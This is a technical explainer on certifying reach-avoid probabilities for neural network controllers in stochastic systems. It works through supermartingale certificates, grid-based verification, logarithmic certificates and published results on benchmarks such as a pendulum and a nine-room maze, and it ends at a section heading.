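# Certified Reach-Avoid Probabilities and Horizons on Neural Control Benchmarks

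## What a certified reach-avoid probability says

A reach-avoid probability is the probability that a system enters a set of target states without first entering a set of unsafe states. For example, it could be the probability that a drone reaches its landing pad without hitting a building. Wind, sensor noise and worn motors make the outcome random, so an engineer can rarely prove that the drone will always arrive safely. For some small mathematical models, though, an engineer can prove that the probability is at least, say, 0.9, and this proved lower limit is called a certified bound.

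The controller in these systems is a neural network, usually trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) notes that most safety-aware reinforcement learning methods optimise the expected reward and raise the probability of safety only empirically. A certified bound on that probability is proved mathematically. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) presented the first method for proving such a bound over unlimited time in general nonlinear systems with random disturbances.

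### The loop and its sets

At every time step the controller receives the current state of the system, a short list of numbers such as the angle and angular speed of a pendulum, and returns a control, such as a torque at the pivot. State, control and a random disturbance together determine the next state, which goes back to the controller. In symbols:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, ωₜ), where uₜ = π(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the state at step t, uₜ the control, π the neural network and f the model of the physics. The disturbance ωₜ is a fresh random draw from the same distribution at each step. The state dimension is the number of variables in x.

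Three sets of states define the task for this loop. Every run begins in the start set, should enter the target set, and must stay out of the unsafe set until it does. The reach-avoid event happens if xₜ is in the target set at some step t and no state up to and including step t is unsafe. A certified bound p comes with a proof that this event has probability at least p from every state in the start set. The failure bound is 1 − p, so a certified bound of 0.99 means that at most one run in a hundred fails on average.

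### A cart worked by hand

A cart stands on a rail at one of the marks 0, 1, 2 and 3. Mark 0 is the target and has a buffer behind it, and mark 3 is a drop. Runs start at mark 1 or mark 2. The controller, which could be a simple neural network, always commands a move of one mark toward the buffer. With probability 0.2, a gust pushes the cart two marks the other way. The cart therefore moves one mark toward the target with probability 0.8 and one mark toward the drop with probability 0.2.

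Let h₁ and h₂ be the reach-avoid probabilities from marks 1 and 2. From mark 1 the cart either arrives at once or moves to mark 2, so h₁ = 0.8 + 0.2h₂. From mark 2 it either moves to mark 1 or falls, so h₂ = 0.8h₁. The solution is h₁ = 20/21, about 0.952, and h₂ = 16/21, about 0.762.

With a continuous state, there is one such equation for each of uncountably many states. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, describe exact computation as generally intractable even for simple linear systems. Researchers therefore look for a certificate, which is a function of the state whose checked properties imply a bound. The simplest candidate for the cart is its position, V(x) = x. On average V falls by 0.6 at each step, so its average value at the end of a run cannot exceed its value at the start. A run ends at 0 or at 3, so that final average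 is three times the failure probability. Failure therefore has probability at most 1/3 from mark 1 and at most 2/3 from mark 2. Mark 2 gives the certified lower bound on success for the whole start set, 1/3, which is valid but far below the true value of 0.762.

The same argument works for any function that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and never rises on average while the cart is at mark 1 or 2. Some of these functions give better bounds.

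| Certificate | Success from mark 1, at least | Success from mark 2, at least | Certified bound for the start set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(x) = x | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| V(x) = 2ˣ − 1 | 0.857 | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| V(x) = 4ˣ − 1 | 0.952 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| True probability | 0.952 | 0.762 | |

The cart, controller and gusts are the same in every row, so a low certified bound may reflect a poor controller or just a poor certificate, and the bound alone is not enough to tell which.

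Laurenti and Lahijanian give a published example of this for safety over a fixed number of steps. Their system has one variable and no controller, and each step adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Runs start between −0.25 and 0.25 and must stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. The true probability that they do is 0.9884. The crudest certificate, which is one on unsafe states and zero elsewhere, gives a lower bound of 0. A neural-network certificate gives 0.802, polynomials level off at 0.8386 even at degree 16, and dividing the interval into cells of width 0.02 gives 0.975. All of these bounds are correct, but their differences are easier to see as failure probabilities. The true failure probability is 0.0116, and the best polynomial gives an upper bound of 0.1614, almost fourteen times as high.

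With most existing conditions, failing to find a certificate does not mean that the system violates its specification, as Xue (2026) stresses in *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*.

### The bound belongs to the model

Suppose the gusts hit the real cart with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2. The true probability from mark 2 drops to 0.620, so the certified bound of 0.762 is false for the real cart, even though its proof is correct. The weaker bound of 0.571 still holds, because 2ˣ − 1 does not rise on average as long as gusts have a probability of at most 1/3. Some loose bounds tolerate such a change, but a reader can rely on this only where somebody has proved the bound for the whole range of disturbances.

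As Chatterjee and colleagues put it, the models behind most control tasks are imperfect approximations that engineers infer from data. The random disturbance is included partly to represent this error, but its distribution is itself an assumption. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) take the dynamics and the range of the disturbance as known and learn about its distribution only from samples. Their guarantee therefore comes with a second number, a confidence over the draw of the samples, because an unlucky draw could lead the procedure to accept a bad certificate.

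### Simulated frequencies

The usual alternative to a proof is to simulate many runs and count. The share of successes, with a confidence interval, is a Monte Carlo estimate. For the cart at mark 2, a batch of 1,000 runs will usually produce between 735 and 788 successes. A batch with 771 would give a frequency of 0.771 and a 95 percent interval from about 0.745 to 0.797. That is much closer to the truth than the certified 0.333 or 0.571, but it can lie on either side of it, and about one interval in twenty misses the true value altogether. (Rare failures also need very large numbers of runs.)

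The choice of start states matters more than sampling error here. If each simulated run starts at mark 1 or mark 2 with equal chance, the frequency settles near 0.857. This correctly estimates the average over starts, but a certified bound has to cover the lower value at mark 2, which is 0.762.

Xue deals with this by simulating each start state separately. For a system with two variables, Xue simulated 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps from each of 10,000 start states and kept the lowest frequency, 0.8445. Xue's highest certified bound for the same system was 0.83. The two values agree well, but Xue states that the simulated value is not a guarantee, because it comes from a finite number of start states and steps. The certified value covers every start state and unlimited time, up to numerical errors in the optimisation software.

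### Horizons, and why the run ends at the target

The horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time, that a guarantee covers. From mark 2, the cart reaches the target within two steps with probability 0.64, within four with probability 0.742, and eventually with probability 0.762. More time never lowers this probability, so a reach-avoid bound for a short horizon is also valid for any longer one. The corresponding failure bound counts every run still under way at that shorter deadline as a failure, even if nothing dangerous has happened.

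When the only requirement is to stay out of the unsafe set, with no target to reach, a longer horizon can never raise the probability of success. An upper bound on the probability of ever leaving the safe set is therefore also an upper bound on the probability of leaving it within N steps, a relation that *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) uses to compare the two cases. The reverse does not hold, because the system may leave the safe set after step N.

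The difference is much larger over an infinite horizon. Suppose the cart keeps running after it reaches the buffer. The controller holds it there, but at each step a gust still pushes it out to mark 1 with probability 0.2. Three gusts in a row, which have a probability of 0.008, carry it from the buffer to the drop. An endless run will eventually contain such a streak, and a cart at the buffer falls after 135 steps on average. The probability of staying safe forever is therefore zero, while the reach-avoid probability is still 0.762.

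Realistic noise models often behave like this. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with additive Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set. The system eventually leaves the set with probability one, but it may well reach the target first. Wu and colleagues prove that, when disturbances have a known bounded range, some start state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a region that no disturbance in that range can push the system out of. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) gives a similar result for systems with a free choice of controller. If there is no "attractor" inside the set, the path leaves it with probability one under any control policy.

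Infinite-horizon reach-avoid studies normally avoid the problem by ending the run when the system reaches the target. The guarantee then doesn't cover what happens afterward. If a drone has a certified probability of 0.9 of reaching a landing pad, a gust could still blow it off the pad a second later.

Safety alone has the opposite weakness, since a drone that never takes off can stay safe without reaching its target. Safety probabilities and reach-avoid probabilities should therefore not share a ranking, even though one method can often certify both. Žikelić and colleagues, for instance, obtain a safety bound from their reach-avoid certificate by leaving the target set empty.

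### Checking a controller or training one

In verification, the controller is fixed and the task is to find a certificate for it. In joint training, a program adjusts the controller and the certificate together until the proof succeeds. *Neural Control with Certificates for Safe Autonomy* (Zikelic, 2025) gives both problems the same probability requirement over all start states, and they differ only in whether the controller is an input or an output.

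Training a controller and certificate together is easier than certifying a fixed controller. Žikelić and colleagues briefly trained controllers for three tasks, then searched for certificates with the controllers frozen. The search failed on all three. When they let the program change the controllers as well, it certified 96.7 percent on a linear system with two variables and 80.9 percent on a collision-avoidance task. It still failed on an inverted pendulum, which the team takes as a sign that the method needs a decent controller to start from. The frozen controllers may have been bad, or they may have been adequate but hard to certify; the experiment does not show which. The certified percentages apply only to the changed controllers, so they are of little use to someone who cannot retrain a controller already in service.

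A study's wording does not always make clear which problem it solves. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) pose verification as their central problem, but their program also updates the controller, and they state that they effectively synthesize a new one.

### Reading a published figure

A reader needs to know the status of the controller and the facts in the table below, which uses Xue's two-variable system as an example. That system has no controller, and its update equations multiply each of the two disturbances by 0.01.

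| Fact | Why it matters | Xue's example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | It is a lower limit, for reach-avoid or for safety alone | Reach-avoid, at least 0.83 |
| Horizon | Longer horizons help reach-avoid and hurt safety | Infinite |
| Time step | It converts steps into seconds; a discrete-time proof does not cover the moments between steps | 0.01 time units, if the model is a discretised differential equation |
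| State dimension | The cost of most methods grows steeply with it | 2 |
| Disturbance | The bound can fail under any other distribution | Uniform on [−0.01, 0.01] and on [−10, 10] |
| Start set | The bound covers its worst state | Disc of radius 0.1 around (0, −0.7) |
| Target set | A larger target is easier to reach | Disc of radius 0.32 around (0, 0.5) |
| Unsafe set | A larger one is harder to avoid | Everything outside the disc of radius 1 around the origin |

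The sets matter as much as the probability. With the same controller and gusts, removing mark 2 from the cart's start set raises the best possible bound from 0.762 to 0.952 and cuts the failure bound to a fifth of its previous value.

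## Pendulum, linear system and obstacle avoidance certified at 90 to 93 percent

The first neural controllers with a certified reach-avoid bound over unlimited time steered three models with two state variables each: a linear system, an inverted pendulum and an agent that has to avoid two obstacles. Žikelić and colleagues (AAAI 2023) certified reach-avoid probabilities of 93.3, 92.1 and 90.4 percent on them. Badings and colleagues have since reached 99.9999 percent on the same tasks with a modified certificate, but the underlying proof is still the one from the 2023 paper.

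### Four conditions on a function

The certificate is a reach-avoid supermartingale, or RASM. Fix the probability p to be certified, which must be below 1, and write λ for 1/(1 − p). A continuous function V of the state is a RASM if it meets four conditions:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 in every start state.
3. V(x) ≥ λ in every unsafe state.
4. There is a fixed number ε > 0 such that, from every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ λ, the average of V at the next step is at most V(x) − ε.

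The cart from the previous section gives a small example. Its certificate 2ˣ − 1 has the values 1, 3 and 7 at marks 1, 2 and 3. Dividing by 3 brings the start values to 1/3 and 1 and the value at the drop to 7/3. The function falls on average by at least 0.13 from both start marks, so it is a RASM with λ = 7/3, and it certifies p = 1 − 3/7 = 0.571, as before. (The sharper 4ˣ − 1 stays exactly level on average and so narrowly misses the fourth condition. A base slightly below 4 would meet it and give almost the same bound.)

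Chatterjee and colleagues describe the RASM as combining two older certificates. The first, a ranking supermartingale, has only the first and fourth conditions, and it must fall on average everywhere outside the target. It proves that the system reaches the target with probability one but gives no information about what happens on the way. The second, a stochastic barrier function without a time limit, keeps the levels 1 and λ but has no target, and its expected value may stay constant instead of falling. It therefore bounds only the probability of ever entering the unsafe set.

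### Why the conditions imply the bound

For a run from any start state, Xₜ is the value of V at time t until the run enters the target or V reaches λ or more. From then on, Xₜ stays at 0 in the first case and at λ in the second.

This sequence is a nonnegative supermartingale, meaning that its values are random, never negative, and never rise on average. During the run, the fourth condition makes V fall by at least ε on average. Replacing the next value with 0 or λ never raises it, because V is never negative and λ replaces only values at least as large. After the run ends, Xₜ stays constant.

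Every run also ends with probability one. The sequence starts at 1 or less, loses at least ε on average with each step, and cannot go below 0, so the average number of steps before it stops is at most 1/ε. The proof needs ε to be positive only here, to rule out a run that stays forever outside both the target and the unsafe set.

It remains to limit the share of runs that end at λ. Look at the sequence after n steps. Its average is still at most 1. Runs that have reached λ by then contribute λ times their probability to this average, and the other runs contribute at least zero, so λ times the probability of having reached λ is at most 1. The same holds for every n, and so for unlimited time:

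P(Xₜ ever reaches λ) ≤ X₀/λ ≤ 1/λ = 1 − p

This is the maximal inequality for nonnegative supermartingales. All other runs, which have probability at least p, end at 0. They entered the target before V reached λ, so they avoided every unsafe state, because V is at least λ in all of them.

For p = 0.9 the level λ is 10. V starts at 1 or less and must reach at least 10 before a run can become unsafe. V tends to fall at every step, and the probability that it ever reaches 10 is at most 10 percent. A start state where V is 0.5 has a failure bound of 5 percent, so the certificate also shows which start states have stronger guarantees. For p = 0.99 the level is 100, and for p = 0.999999 it is a million. At p = 1 it would be infinite, so the method cannot certify a probability of 1 when there is an unsafe set.

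The proof is also conservative, because it counts a run as failed when V reaches λ, even if the system later recovers and reaches the target safely.

### The learner and the verifier

Nobody knows a formula for such a V when the controller is a neural network, so Žikelić and colleagues search for one in the form of a second neural network. Both networks have two hidden layers of 128 units. They first train the controller for 100 iterations with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set. Two programs then run alternately.

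The learner adjusts both networks to reduce a penalty, which adds up violations of the second, third and fourth conditions at a finite list of states and includes a term for networks whose output changes too steeply. The first condition needs no training because the last layer of V can only produce positive numbers. The learner estimates the average in the fourth condition from sampled disturbances. An error in this estimate does not invalidate the final guarantee, because the verifier does not use it.

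The verifier divides the state space into a grid of cells and checks the second and third conditions with interval arithmetic. It passes each cell through the network as a range of inputs and computes, layer by layer, upper and lower bounds on the output. If the upper bound is at most 1 on every cell that overlaps the start set, the second condition holds throughout that set. The verifier checks the third condition the same way, using lower bounds.

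The fourth condition is harder, because there is no known formula for the average output of a neural network under random inputs. The verifier splits the range of the disturbance into small pieces, computes an upper limit on V at the next step for each piece, and weights these limits by the probabilities of the pieces. The sum is an upper limit on the average, but for one grid point only. To cover all the states between grid points, the verifier demands a larger fall than the definition does. At each grid point x̃ it checks that

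average of V at the next step < V(x̃) − τK, where K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1)

Here τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the model and the controller, which limit how fast their outputs change. The margin τK covers the error from checking only grid points. If the true state differs from the grid point by at most τ, the control differs by at most L_π · τ, the next state by at most L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ, and V at the next state by at most L_V times that. V at the current state differs by at most L_V · τ. These two bounds on V add up to τK, so if V falls by more than τK at a grid point, it also falls at every state within τ of it.

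If all checks succeed, the program returns the controller with its bound. Otherwise it adds the states where a check failed to the learner's list, refines the grid and trains again. After three hours it stops and returns "unknown", which doesn't show whether the controller, the certificate or the grid caused the failure.

Because of the margin, certifying a higher probability takes a much finer grid. Badings and colleagues point out that V has to rise from 1 to λ over the distance between the start set and the unsafe set, so L_V is at least (λ − 1) divided by that distance. On the pendulum described below, the distance is 0.3, so a bound of 90 percent needs L_V of at least 30 and a bound of 99 percent needs at least 330. With everything else unchanged, the grid then has to be eleven times finer in each direction to keep the same margin, which takes 121 times as many points for two state variables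 and 14,641 times as many for four. The grid may need to be finer still, because the program uses upper limits on its networks' Lipschitz constants in place of the exact values, and these limits can be far too large.

### The three tasks

In all three tasks, the random numbers ω follow a triangular distribution on [−1, 1], with density 1 − |ω| and a standard deviation of about 0.41. The disturbance is therefore bounded, unlike Gaussian noise. The controls are bounded too, and in the first two tasks the model clips them to [−1, 1].

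The linear system has the equations

x₁′ = x₁ + 0.045x₂ + 0.45u + 0.01ω₁ and x₂′ = 0.9x₂ + 0.5u + 0.005ω₂

where the prime marks the next step. It is linear except for the cut-off on the control u.

The pendulum comes from OpenAI Gym, a collection of reinforcement-learning exercises, with noise added. Its state consists of the angle θ from upright and the angular speed v. With the published parameters the equations come to

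v′ = 0.9v + 0.75 sin θ + 8u + noise and θ′ = θ + 0.05v′ + 0.01ω₂

Gravity pulls the pendulum away from upright, but the motor is much stronger than gravity at the small angles in this task.

In the obstacle task, the state is the agent's position in the plane. At each step the agent moves by 0.2 times a direction vector plus 0.05 times a random vector. Away from the obstacles, the controller sets the direction. Near an obstacle, the control has less effect and the dynamics pull the agent toward the obstacle, so a late correction may not help.

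| | Linear system | Pendulum | Obstacle avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| State space | Both variables in [−1.5, 1.5] | Both in [−0.7, 0.7] | Both in [−1, 1] |
| Start set | x₁ from 0.2 to 0.25 or from −0.25 to −0.2; x₂ in [−0.1, 0.1] | Both in [−0.3, 0.3] | x₁ from 0.9 to 1 or from −1 to −0.9; x₂ in [−0.6, 0.6] |
| Target set | Both in [−0.2, 0.2] | Both in [−0.2, 0.2] | Both in [−0.2, 0.2] |
| Unsafe set | x₁ ≥ 1.4 with x₂ ≥ 0, or x₁ ≤ −1.4 with x₂ ≤ 0 | θ ≥ 0.6 with v ≥ 0, or θ ≤ −0.6 with v ≤ 0 | x₁ in [−0.3, 0.3] with x₂ ≥ 0.7 or x₂ ≤ −0.7 |
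| Largest disturbance per step | 0.01 on x₁, 0.005 on x₂ | 0.01 on θ, plus the noise on v | 0.05 on each coordinate |
| Horizon | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

The pendulum is unsafe when it leans by 0.6 or more and is not swinging back. Nearly half of its start set, by area, already lies in the target, but this does not raise the certified bound, which must hold for the worst start state.

The linear task is easier than its bound suggests. Its start set touches the target, and the unsafe states are more than one unit away. A constant control of −0.2 from the right-hand strip, or +0.2 from the left-hand one, brings every start state into the target in one step, whatever the disturbance, so some controller succeeds with probability one. A failure bound of several percent must therefore come from the learned controller, the certificate or the grid check.

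### The certified values

For each task, Žikelić and colleagues ran the search with several values of p and reported the highest that succeeded. Their appendix also describes a final correction. After a successful check, the program shifts and rescales V so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest value on the start set is 1, then reads a slightly better bound from the lowest value on the unsafe set. (For this to be valid, V also has to fall on average up to the new level.)

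For comparison, Žikelić and colleagues adapted the ranking supermartingale. They trained it without regard to the unsafe set, then compared its lowest value on unsafe states with its highest value on start states. If the lowest unsafe value is six times the highest start value, the probability of failure is at most one sixth.

| Task | Simpler certificate | RASM | Failure bound with the RASM | Growth of V from start to unsafe set |
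|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% | 6.7% | 14.9-fold |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | 7.9% | 12.7-fold |
| Obstacle avoidance | Failed | 90.4% | 9.6% | 10.4-fold |

The last column follows from the bound, since V has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − p). On the pendulum, the simpler certificate grows only 1.9-fold, so it can't rule out failure in more than half of all runs. Its training does nothing to raise the values on unsafe states. Adding the third condition raises them, which cuts the pendulum's failure bound from 52.1 to 7.9 percent.

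These figures are the best results of a search, and the same search can give different results. In the repair experiment described earlier, the team gave the controllers only 20 iterations of PPO instead of 100. With both networks free to change, the search then failed on the pendulum and certified only 80.9 percent on obstacle avoidance. But it certified 96.7 percent on the linear system, so the 93.3 percent from the main experiment was not the method's limit on that task.

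Badings and colleagues provide a second check, because they wrote their own version of the program with ordinary RASMs as a baseline for their improved one. They made ten attempts at each probability, with a limit of 30 minutes per attempt, and counted a probability as certified if at least eight attempts succeeded. The baseline reached 99.9 percent on the linear system, but only 80 percent on the pendulum and on obstacle avoidance, where it failed at 90. It had larger networks than the original experiment and a sixth of the time. Loose Lipschitz constants also held it back. When Badings and colleagues kept ordinary RASMs but computed tighter constants, the program certified 99 percent on obstacle avoidance, while on the pendulum it succeeded at 90 percent and failed at 95. The 92.1 and 90.4 percent bounds are valid for the controllers found with them, but someone who repeats the search may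 not obtain them.

### Nine rooms and a task in stages

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to tasks with several reach-avoid stages in a row, possibly with a choice of routes. The test is a square maze, three units wide, with nine rooms and walls that the agent must not touch. The state is again a position in the plane. The control and a triangular disturbance together move the agent by at most 0.1 per step. Runs start in a square of side 0.2 in the middle of one corner room, and the target is a square of the same size in the opposite corner room.

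The original method fails when applied to the whole task at once. PPO produces a controller that usually reaches the target but sometimes hits a wall, and the search for a certificate runs out of time. The extended program therefore places a square of side 0.2 in the middle of every room and treats each trip between squares as a separate task with its own controller and RASM. For each task, it searches for the highest probability it can certify within four hours.

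The bounds for successive stages multiply. Suppose the first stage reaches its square with probability at least p₁, and the second stage succeeds with probability at least p₂ from every state in that square. The disturbances after arrival are independent of those before, so the agent completes both stages with probability at least p₁p₂. The first guarantee ends on arrival, but this does not matter because the controllers switch at that moment.

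The table lists every stage for which the program found a certificate, from the highest bound to the lowest, followed by the whole journey. Each pair of numbers is a room's horizontal position and then its vertical position, counted from 0. The horizon is infinite for every row.

| Stage | Certified bound | Failure bound |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | 75.1% | 24.9% |
| (2, 1) to (2, 2) | 74.5% | 25.5% |
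| (1, 1) to (1, 2) | 73.3% | 26.7% |
| (0, 0) to (0, 1) | 72.3% | 27.7% |
| (0, 1) to (1, 1) | 72.2% | 27.8% |
| (1, 0) to (2, 0) | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| (1, 2) to (2, 1) | 68.5% | 31.5% |
| (0, 1) to (2, 1) | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| (0, 0) to (2, 0) | 57.7% | 42.3% |
| Whole journey, (0, 0) to (2, 2), in stages | 33.0% | 67.0% |
| Whole journey as a single stage | Failed | None |

The certified route runs through (0, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 2) in three stages, whose bounds multiply to 33.1 percent, matching the reported 33.0 up to rounding. The probability of failure over the whole route is therefore at most 67 percent. The true probability may be much lower, since the simulated paths of the three controllers never touch a wall in the published plots, but too few paths are plotted to tell how much lower.

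The same paper proves that a RASM guarantees a reach-avoid probability slightly higher than 1 − 1/λ. The expected value of a RASM V shrinks by at least a constant factor γ < 1 at each step. If no step is longer than Δ, V can rise by at most L_V · Δ per step, so a run needs at least N = ⌊(λ − 1)/(L_V · Δ)⌋ steps to climb from 1 to λ. The expected decrease over these steps lowers the failure bound from 1/λ to γᴺ/λ. Žikelić and colleagues illustrate the gain with γ = 0.99, L_V = 5 and Δ = 0.1. At λ = 100, the guaranteed probability then rises from 99 percent to almost 99.9 percent.

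But those numbers cannot occur together in the maze. A function with a Lipschitz constant of 5 needs a distance of about 20 to rise from 1 to 100, and the maze is only 3 units wide. The inequality Badings and colleagues use for L_V implies that N is at most the distance from the start set to the nearest unsafe state, divided by Δ. With a wall five steps away and γ = 0.99, the failure bound shrinks by only 5 percent of its value, so the improvement is small in rooms with nearby walls.

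The overall bound therefore still falls quickly as tasks get longer. If every stage had a bound of 69 percent, about the average along the certified route, the overall bound would be 16 percent for five stages and between 2 and 3 percent for ten. An overall bound of 90 percent requires about 96.5 percent per stage for three stages and about 99 percent for ten. Small failure bounds roughly add up, so a task with ten times as many stages needs a failure bound about ten times smaller per stage to keep the same overall bound.

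Splitting a journey into more stages can also lower the certified probability. The program certified 57.7 percent for the direct trip from (0, 0) to (2, 0), while going through the room between them gives 75.1 percent times 71.4 percent, or 53.6 percent. The agent has to pass through the middle square on the way, and the 71.4 percent bound assumes that it arrives at the worst point of that square. Extra stages help only where the search for a certificate covering a longer trip fails.

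## The same tasks certified at 99.9999 percent, and a four-variable drone

The best certified failure bound for the pendulum fell from 7.9 percent in 2023 to one in a million by 2025, for the same task and by the same proof. The improvement came from changing the form of the certificate and the way a program checks it. In *Learning-Based Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Policies*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) first kept the ordinary RASM and sped up its verification with tighter Lipschitz constants and a grid refined only where necessary. The final version, which they presented at the conference Computer Aided Verification in July 2025, also replaces the RASM with its logarithm.

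### Why the ordinary certificate fails at high probabilities

The Lipschitz constant of an ordinary RASM is at least (λ − 1)/d, where λ is 1/(1 − p) and d is the distance between the start and unsafe sets. On the pendulum d is 0.3, so certifying p = 0.999999 requires a constant of at least 999,999/0.3, or about 3.3 million.

That requires a grid too fine to be practical. At a start state, V is at most 1, and it can never go below 0, so it cannot fall by more than 1. The safety margin in the grid check must therefore be smaller than 1. In the pendulum model, two nearby states can end up 1.79 times as far apart after one step, even with the same control. The margin is therefore at least 1.79 times 3.3 million times τ, where τ is the largest distance from a state to its grid point, so τ must be below 0.00000017. Covering just the part of the start set outside the target would take about seven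 trillion cells.

### The logarithmic conditions

The natural logarithm of a million is only 13.8. A certificate that must rise from 0 to 13.8 over a distance of 0.3 needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 46.

| Certified bound | λ | Smallest possible constant, ordinary RASM | Smallest possible constant, logarithmic RASM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 13.3 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 30 | 7.7 |
| 99% | 100 | 330 | 15.4 |
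| 99.9% | 1,000 | 3,330 | 23.0 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 33,330 | 30.7 |
| 99.9999% | 1,000,000 | 3,333,330 | 46.1 |

Each tenfold cut in the failure bound multiplies the requirement for an ordinary RASM by about ten. For the logarithmic one it adds 7.7.

A logarithmic RASM is a continuous function V of the state, which may be negative, with three properties:

1. V(x) ≤ 0 in every start state.
2. V(x) ≥ ln λ in every unsafe state.
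3. There is a fixed number ε > 0 such that, from every state x outside the target where V(x) ≤ ln λ, ln E[exp V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − ε. Here x′ is the random next state and E the average over the disturbance.

If V has these properties, exp V is an ordinary RASM, and the proof from the previous section applies unchanged. Exp V is positive everywhere, at most 1 on the start set and at least λ on the unsafe set. By the third property, its expected value after each step is at most e^(−ε) times its current value. This also gives the fixed minimum decrease that an ordinary RASM needs. The state space is closed and bounded, so exp V has a smallest value above zero, and the expected decrease is always at least 1 − e^(−ε) times that value.

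The third property is stricter than requiring V to fall on average. Suppose V is 0 now, and at the next step it is −2 with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.2. V then falls by 1 on average, but the average of exp V rises from 1 to 4.13, whose logarithm is 1.42, so the condition fails. Bounding the probability of a rare failure requires giving this heavy weight to rare large jumps toward the unsafe set.

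### The changed grid check

Having a flatter function would not help much if the verifier still had to check exp V, which is as steep as before. The check itself therefore has to work with logarithms. At each grid point x̃ the verifier tests whether

ln E[exp V(x′)] < V_min − τK, where K = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1)

The verifier uses interval arithmetic to compute V_min, a lower bound on V over the whole cell. K has one fewer term than in the 2023 check because V_min already accounts for the variation of V within the cell.

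Moving from the grid point to another state in its cell changes V at the next step by at most τK, which multiplies exp V by at most e^(τK). The margin on the right-hand side is a division by the same factor, so the two cancel. The margin is therefore a percentage of exp V at the current state, and is small in absolute terms wherever exp V is small. The old check, applied to exp V, would subtract τK/(1 − p) in every cell, because exp V may be that steep near the unsafe set.

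Badings and colleagues illustrate the difference for p = 0.9999 at a point where V_min is 5, and exp V is therefore 148.4, using K = 20 and τ = 0.001, values that correspond to their results. The new check accepts the cell if the average of exp V at the next step is below 145.5, a fall of 2 percent. The old check would require an average below −51.6, which is impossible because exp V is always positive. To make the old check as lenient as the new one, the grid would have to be more than 60 times finer in each direction. It would then have at least 3,600 times as many points with two variables and about 13 million times as many with four.

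The verifier also no longer refines the whole grid at once. When a check fails, it first tests whether the grid point itself violates the true condition. If it does, no finer grid can help, and the verifier returns the point to the learner as a counterexample. If not, the verifier splits only the cell around that point, using the observed fall in V divided by K to decide how finely.

K also gets smaller when the verifier treats the effects of state and control separately. On the pendulum, a change in the state alters the next state by at most 1.79 times as much, while a change in the torque alters it by up to 8.4 times as much. The formula above applies the larger number to both. With a typical learned controller, whose Lipschitz constant is about 0.5, separating the two effects cuts K by more than half.

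### A tighter Lipschitz constant for the networks

L_V and L_π still have to be bounded, because computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is intractable. Žikelić and colleagues used the usual shortcut, which is to compute a constant for each layer and multiply them. The product is a valid upper bound but is often loose.

A network from the paper, with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, shows why. Its hidden neurons compute

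h₁ = max(0, 4x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂)

and the output is h₁ + 2h₂. A unit change in x₁ can change the hidden layer by 4 + 1 = 5 in total. A unit change in the hidden layer can change the output by 2, through h₂. The product is 10.

This overcounts, because 4 of the 5 is the change in h₁, which is multiplied by only 1 in the output. To correct this, Badings and colleagues weight each neuron by its influence on the layers after it. Here h₁ gets a weight of ½ and h₂ a weight of 1. The weighted effect of a unit change in x₁ is then 4 × ½ + 1 = 3, and the product becomes 3 × 2 = 6. Their algorithm finds the best weights for any network in a single pass from the output layer back to the input.

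They combine this with an older result about activation functions. The function max(0, z) equals half of z plus half of |z|. For the first half, the network is linear, so its layers can be multiplied together before taking absolute values. This gives 2x₁ + x₂, with a constant of 2, because some positive and negative effects cancel. The other half keeps the bound of 6. The average of 2 and 6 is 4, which is the exact constant, since moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) raises the output from 0 to 4.

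The computation takes about 0.2 seconds the first time and 0.2 milliseconds after that. Speed matters because the constants change whenever the learner changes the networks. Badings and colleagues also ran LipBaB, a program that keeps improving its bound until it finds the exact constant. Its first bound took half a second and was on average 40 percent larger than the fast method's, and it usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a smaller one.

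For the pendulum certificates at 99.9999 percent, the fast method gives an average Lipschitz constant of 120. After ten minutes, LipBaB narrows the true value to between 67 and 81. The theoretical minimum is 46, so the learned certificates are not much steeper than necessary, and much of the gap between 120 and 46 comes from the fast method's overestimate.

Taking 120 for the certificate gives a K of about 690 on the pendulum. On the initial grid, with τ = 0.01 and about 20,000 cells, V would have to fall by almost 7 in a single step, which is half of its total rise from 0 to 13.8. At τ = 0.001, the required fall is 0.7. Even refining every cell to that size would take only about two million cells.

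### Seven probabilities and ten attempts

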